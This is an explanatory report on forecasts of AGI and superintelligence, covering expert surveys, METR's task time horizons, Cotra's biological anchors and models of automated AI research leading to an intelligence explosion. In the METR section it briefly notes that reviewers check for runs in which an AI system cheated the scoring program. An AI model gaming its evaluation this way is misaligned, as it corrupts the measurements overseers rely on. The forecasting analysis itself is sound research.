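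The team pointed out that most of its track record comes from questions that resolve within 12 months, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. The forecast is older than GPT-4, but TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) presents it as a January 2026 update.

### AI safety leaders and company leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed their invitees, many of whom lead AI safety organizations. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, and 73% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035.

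The definition is close to AI Impacts' full automation of labor, but leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. AI researchers gave 2098 for full automation, 65 years later than the guests' date. The excluded jobs and the choice of guests may both contribute to the gap. The guests had built careers around concern about AI, and critics complained that most came from one circle of like-minded organizations.

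National security officials, who have less of a professional stake in AI, also expect superintelligence soon. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says most respondents to the institute's survey expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterward.

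Company leaders rarely give probabilities, and they change milestones from one statement to the next. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during" Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In February 2026 he said that, on the current trajectory, "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. He didn't say how an early version would differ from a full one.

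Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Such systems would be close to superintelligence in breadth, but the prediction doesn't specify how much better than humans they would be. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) lists him among the forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025.

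Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that he expected something people could reasonably call AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that". Elon Musk of xAI was the least cautious. In December 2024 he thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He also predicted what would be superintelligence on any definition, writing: "Probability that AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 is ~100%."

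### Why the dates differ

| Group or person | Milestone | Condition | Median, or nearest equivalent | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI (beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation) | Panel majority agrees before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | September 2027 to August 2028, depending on the copy | Mid-2026 |
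| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | November 2030 to October 2032, depending on the copy | Mid-2026 |
| Metaculus | Superintelligence | Weak AGI exists | 42 months after weak AGI | February 2025 |
| Samotsvety | AGI (adversarial Turing test) | None | 2041 (average of eight medians) | January 2023 |
| AI safety leaders | AGI (can do over 90% of 2025 jobs) | None | 2033 | February 2026 |
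| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | No major disruption to science | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | No deliberate slowdown | No single median; 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Altman | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | Current trajectory | No median; a couple of years | February 2026 |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | None stated | No median; 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
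| Hassabis | AGI | None stated | No median; five to ten years | August 2025 |
| Musk | AI exceeds all humans combined | None stated | No median; about 100% by 2030 | December 2024 |

Nobody has measured how much of this spread comes from each cause, but two comparisons suggest that definitions account for a few years among people who expect AGI soon. On Metaculus, replacing the easier definition with the harder one moves the date by three or four years. One of the AI safety leaders said that leaving out physical work would bring their dates forward by one to three years. Definitions therefore can't account for most of the 17 years between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts. The safety leaders' definition is harder to meet in one way, because it includes physical jobs, which LEAP's excludes. It is easier in other ways, because it covers only 90% of jobs and doesn't require a product on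 sale or a panel's agreement.

Much of that 17-year gap probably comes from who was asked. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety and to make forecasts on Metaculus. LEAP has some of the same selection bias. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of the people they invited. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for both imbalances didn't meaningfully change the results of the first three waves, but as with AI Impacts' surveys, that doesn't rule out non-response bias.

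Company leaders also have money at stake, since a belief that AGI is near helps them raise capital and recruit staff. This is a good reason to distrust their dates, though the dates could still be right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had been the furthest off, because they expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Altman's couple of years gives two to six years, but a ratio drawn from 18 months of ordinary product progress may not hold for superintelligence.

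Even so, forecasters still disagree widely. Samotsvety's eight forecasters had discussed the subject together and used one definition, but their medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. In LEAP's first three waves, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Profession explains little of the disagreement between experts, since computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry gave much the same range of answers. LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

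Forecasters who disagree about the date still tend to revise it in the same direction. FutureSearch tracked well-known forecasters using roughly the same definition, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, and the AI Futures Project's dates had become slightly earlier again by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These people follow the same model releases and read one another's work, so a dozen revisions in one direction may be little more evidence than one.

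## How can a date be derived from trends in computing power and task length?

Forecasters can calculate a date, rather than ask people for one, by extending a steady trend until it reaches the level at which AI would become powerful enough to matter. The arithmetic is easy once they have chosen that level. Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 with the computing power needed to train an AI system. Many forecasters now use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

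### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report usually known as "biological anchors". In it she estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

She began by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had done it, so she looked for comparisons in biology. The simplest one treats training as the equivalent of growing up. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then over roughly 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) it does

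10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

At the other extreme, she put the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹. Three more anchors assumed an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain, and used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. They differed in how long the network would have to act before getting feedback on its performance. The sixth anchor based the network's size on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three neural network anchors, 10% each to the genome and evolution, and 5% to the human lifetime. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of them applied.

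Next she projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of US economic output. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She then calculated, for each future year, the probability that a developer could afford the computation needed. That probability reached 50% around 2050.

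The choice of anchor can move the date by decades. With the middle values of those assumptions, the effective computation a developer can afford doubles about 1.3 times a year. A requirement a thousand times larger takes ten more doublings, which delays the date by almost eight years. The evolution anchor requires 10¹⁷ times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, which delays the date by about 43 years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling.

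Critics call the anchors arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", that the computation biology used to produce intelligence is almost no guide to how much engineers will need, because they will produce it differently. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010. The lifetime anchor also looks too low if taken literally, since companies have trained models with well over 10²⁴ operations and no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution has followed. Defenders of the report reply that the anchors are still useful as rough bounds, since it would be surprising if engineers needed more computation than evolution did. However, the bounds are decades apart, which is too wide a range to give a date.

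Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that it might need less training than she had assumed. Much of the ten-year change therefore came from her choice of which level of AI to forecast, not from new data on prices or spending. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now give central estimates in the 2030s, and they want outsiders to test the models' assumptions as severely as climate scientists test theirs. Mother Jones reports that by November 2026 Cotra had joined METR and was saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

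### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures what tasks AI systems can do, so it doesn't have to guess how much computation intelligence requires. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer.

METR first pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

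The system usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 100% toward zero as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β].

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply that chance falls as *t* increases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

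A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has a β of about 0.84, and the curve predicts that it will succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 12% of tasks that take a month of working time. The 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

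The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems typically finish several times faster than people do when they succeed. The human times come from testers whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that someone who knows the project would be as much as ten times faster.

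### How fast has the horizon grown?

In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR also found and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the 89-day estimate comes from figures it has since revised. After looking at the same data with colleagues that spring, Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time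 of four months and Lifland on four and a half.

The doubling time holds up well against errors in the human completion times. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast by about five months at one doubling every four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also change the doubling time.

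### From a trend to a date

Suppose the question is when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month. A working year of 2,000 hours makes a month 167 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is

log₂(167/16) = 3.4.

On the fastest estimate, task length doubles every 89 days, so AI would reach the target task length in about 10 months. The table repeats the calculation for slower doubling times and for the same model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

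| Starting point, May 2026 | Doublings needed | One every 89 days | One every four months | One every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months (March 2027) | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 17 months (October 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

The six dates span two and a half years, even though they all come from the same model on the same tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by nine months at the four-month doubling rate. Even 80% is too low for many purposes, because a company would not leave an employee unsupervised if one in five of their month-long projects failed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

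These dates are for month-long software tasks. METR's first paper predicted that AI would do many such tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real software work. Many readers took this as a forecast of AGI in five years, which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* calls a misreading.

### How long a task is long enough?

A month is only a round number, and nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let AI do research without people. Kokotajlo used to think an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the figure to one year. Starting from 3.1 hours, a horizon of one working year is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until mid-2029. A three-year horizon would take until about the start of 2030. Lowering the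 threshold therefore brought the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend.

Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder at that time was mid-2028, a year earlier than this calculation gives. He uses the AI Futures Model, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The Automated Coder is only the lowest of his group's milestones.

Sarma and colleagues propose a more modest use for the measurements. They write that officials who had assumed a late date should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects that last several weeks without help. Officials can act on that without knowing exactly how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate research.

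### Will the trend hold?

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Completing a task of several weeks takes planning and the ability to notice and fix mistakes, so an AI system that can do it might need little more training to manage a task of several months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says many people hold this view. One of his readers, who used to hold it, objected that the same isn't true of people, since being able to deliver a large feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to guide a million-line project for years.

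That objection seems right about people, and it suggests that length is a poor summary of what makes long projects hard. But AI systems might still learn the extra skills faster than junior programmers do.

As a test, Todd also used Anthropic's capability index to estimate Mythos Preview's 80% horizon before METR had measured it. His estimate of about six hours would have meant six months of progress in two. METR's figure was about three hours, half his estimate but still about three times the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. One model isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed.

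The best argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of companies' computing power at first, so they could increase that share very quickly. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this rapid growth will stop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, because it can then grow only about as fast as companies' total computing power. Limits on chips and electricity may eventually slow the growth of that total as well.

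A statistical reanalysis also gives reason to doubt that future doublings will come as easily as past ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily each time the length of a task doubles. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, then rises fairly regularly again above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for leading models passed through the easier range as they rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the rapid growth since 2023.

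METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up toward infinity. METR also says it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, so a good fit to past data can't show when growth will level off.

### The top of the scale

The 16 hours in the worked example is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes, and there were few left that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

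METR's measurements were already imprecise for Opus 4.6. Its best estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a statistical artifact.

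Longer tasks would help, but people would have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours.

An easier way is to infer the horizon from a capability index. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Naam. Todd has used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This extrapolates a relationship found among shorter tasks to a range where METR couldn't check it.

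METR has since built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the first results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

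### Tidy tasks and real work

Tasks that a program can score are not typical of work in general. METR rated its original tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning the complications of real work, such as unclear goals. Second Thoughts reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In early results, the trend was fairly similar for tidier and messier tasks, which gave some reason to think that messiness mattered little. But all the tasks were quite tidy, and the AI systems did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that the systems' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

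Tasks that a program can score are also the easiest for AI companies to train on. A company can run reinforcement learning on millions of programming problems because a computer marks the answers, but it can't do this for choosing research topics when it takes two years to learn whether a choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. If so, METR's original tasks overstate progress toward automated research, because much of research consists of deciding what is worth trying.

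METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so even if horizons for every kind of work doubled every four months, the lagging areas would need more than three years to reach the leading areas' current level.

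With the November tasks, METR tried to test judgment directly. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they resemble a senior researcher's work more than repairing a program does.

The starting point may also be much lower for real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting the company's figures upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Growing from 16 minutes to a work-month would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at four months per doubling. He also argues that this horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's, which would make the wait longer.

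## How long would it take to get from automated AI research to superintelligence?

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good and adds that research may run short of something AI can't supply, such as computing power.

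AI Impacts survey respondents and Metaculus users have estimated similar gaps, but without reasoning that others could check. Economists and forecasters have tried to calculate the gap from how research progress depends on the effort put into it.

### A loop that speeds up or slows down

Suppose AI systems do all the research at an AI company that gets no new chips. The systems can still improve the company's software, meaning its training methods, data and code. If they double the software's efficiency, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

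How much that helps depends on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If *r* is 2, a doubling of total effort brings two doublings of efficiency, so a single doubling of efficiency needs √2, or 1.41, times the total effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so it takes 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long. For any value of *r*, each doubling takes

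2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
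| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 13 months | 58 months | 18 years |

When *r* is 2, the times shrink so fast that even an endless series of them adds up to a finite total:

4 / (1 − 0.71) = about 14 months.

Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely efficient in just over a year. Progress continues at a constant pace when *r* is 1, but slows when *r* is 0.7, so that the tenth doubling takes almost five years.

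Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinite result. One reason is that a chip can do only so much useful work, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) concentrates on another limit, the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the first row of the table, the twentieth doubling would take about four hours. Reaching infinite efficiency within 14 months would require infinitely many rounds, so the time per round would have to shrink toward zero. If training a successor always takes at least a month, a company can build at most 12 in a year. Each may be a bigger improvement than the last, but the total improvement would still be finite.

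Progress could still be very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for any speed-up that squeezes years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for the infinite case, so a speed-up could meet the first definition and never meet theirs. They test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

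The table also doesn't show how many doublings separate automated research from superintelligence. Ord points out that growth in efficiency is a "labour explosion", since it provides more AI researchers without making any of them smarter. A company could instead use the gains to train a more capable model. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, models gain about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time the computation used to train them doubles. If doubling software efficiency raises the score as much, ten doublings would add 45 points, nearly three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. But no score on the index marks the point at which a model becomes superintelligent.

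### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They worked on the paper at the research organization Forethought and relied heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on the same estimates in a follow-up paper.

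Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast some kind of software became more efficient with how fast the effort behind it grew. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of different people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two extend below 1, so in those areas the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

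The estimates may also be too high. Companies' computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by comparing growth rates. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and that AI companies' research effort, including the computing power they use for experiments, also triples. The return is then

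ln(3) / ln(3) = 1,

which is exactly the borderline. They also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.5 times a year for initial training at the largest scale to ten times a year for the whole process. Putting those into the same formula gives returns of 0.8 and 2.1. Their version of *r* counts chips as part of the effort, so if the number of chips stayed fixed, the return would be lower.

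The evidence is so weak that a forecast has to spread its probability over a wide range of outcomes. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modeled how much research would speed up when AI first took it over and how far software was from its limits. They guess there is a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

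### Can AI labor replace computing power?

The main objection is that researchers need to test their ideas, which usually means training models. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, each AI researcher would get a thousandth or less of the computing power a human researcher has today.

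Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula, which gives researchers (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*C*) equal weight, is

research pace = [½*L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*C*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose *L* and *C* both start at 1, and *L* rises to a million while *C* stays the same. If σ is 2, research becomes about 250,000 times as fast. As σ approaches 1, the figure approaches a thousand. If σ is 0.8, research becomes 14 times as fast, and no number of researchers could make it more than 16 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, its speed doesn't quite double. When σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually stop helping. A 14-fold speed-up would still let a company do a year's research in less than a month, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating after that.

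Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from changes in the relative price of labor and computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether experiments must grow that way. In a paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call the earlier findings inconclusive.

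Small experiments might be enough, because researchers can already predict how large models will perform from very small training runs, and millions of automated researchers might find better ways to do this. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training, so each chip could test more ideas. Chan and colleagues reply that this alone wouldn't remove the bottleneck if experiments had to keep pace with the largest training runs, because better algorithms make those runs more efficient too.

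The history of algorithms supports the objection. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computation and relatively small gains when it doesn't. Someone who tested it only on small models might have missed its importance. If most good ideas are like this, progress from software alone would stall until companies bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern arose because researchers expected to have large computers and looked for ideas that suited them. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different ideas.

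Training time may also be a bottleneck, since the longest runs take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear how far that can go.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence. He thinks the usual pattern of growth counts against it, because ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical resources run out. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

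The philosopher David Chalmers had defended a version of Good's argument. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that this assumption is what Chalmers needs to prove.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the models based on *r* already assume that ideas get harder to find. The outcome in those models depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. In farming and drug development, companies have needed many more researchers just to keep progress steady, but a better crop or drug doesn't produce more researchers, whereas better AI software would. The record of other fields therefore shows that diminishing returns are common, but not that they would outweigh the growth in the workforce once AI did the research.

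Whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Models gain a fixed number of points on Epoch's index each time computation doubles, which looks like Thorstad's pattern. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that index, and on their scale the same models improve exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right. A better test is how much more research a company gets done when its model gains a point.

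Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Estimates of *r* with intervals that run from well below 1 to well above it are not strong evidence for an extraordinary claim. If he is right, a sudden jump from automated research to superintelligence is unlikely. But superintelligence doesn't require accelerating growth, so steady progress could still reach it more slowly.

### The AI Futures Model

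*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, covers progress from before AI can do all the research to superintelligence. It divides this progress into three stages.

The first stage, the automation of coding, ends with the Automated Coder. The forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons to the length they guess corresponds to this milestone. They then adjust the date because growth in chips and staff may slow, AI already speeds up some research, and the horizon may grow faster than exponentially.

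In the second stage, AI systems acquire research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher level. This stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste at the start, and if its taste improves quickly. A shortage of computing power for experiments slows all of this.

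The third stage is the explosion, if there is one. By then more coding ability hardly helps, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run everything its AI systems can write. Better taste still helps, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". This happens only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In other simulations progress slows, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

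With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than one year, and a 43% chance of less than three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less for this step than for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Its least reliable part may be how it converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else, which the group describes as very rough. In August 2026, the group changed the model so that a better method has no effect until a company has trained a system with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

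### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether progress could already accelerate without more people or chips. If the return to research is 1, this would require each doubling of efficiency to double a company's research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so each point would have to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

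To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since February 2025, this comes to 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 47%. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

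The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year instead of three times, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold is only about 7% a point, which the 9% would already exceed. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold is about 18%.

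Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Olson covered their paper on September 28 in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier work.

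Chan and colleagues calculate that about a year and a half after AI takes over all the research, AI progress could become ten times as fast, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months and use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives an *r* of about 1.4. They also use Ho and Whitfill's estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubled the pace of discovery, the same *r* would give a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months. Both figures hold only if nothing else slows research, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether computing power would do so mixed.

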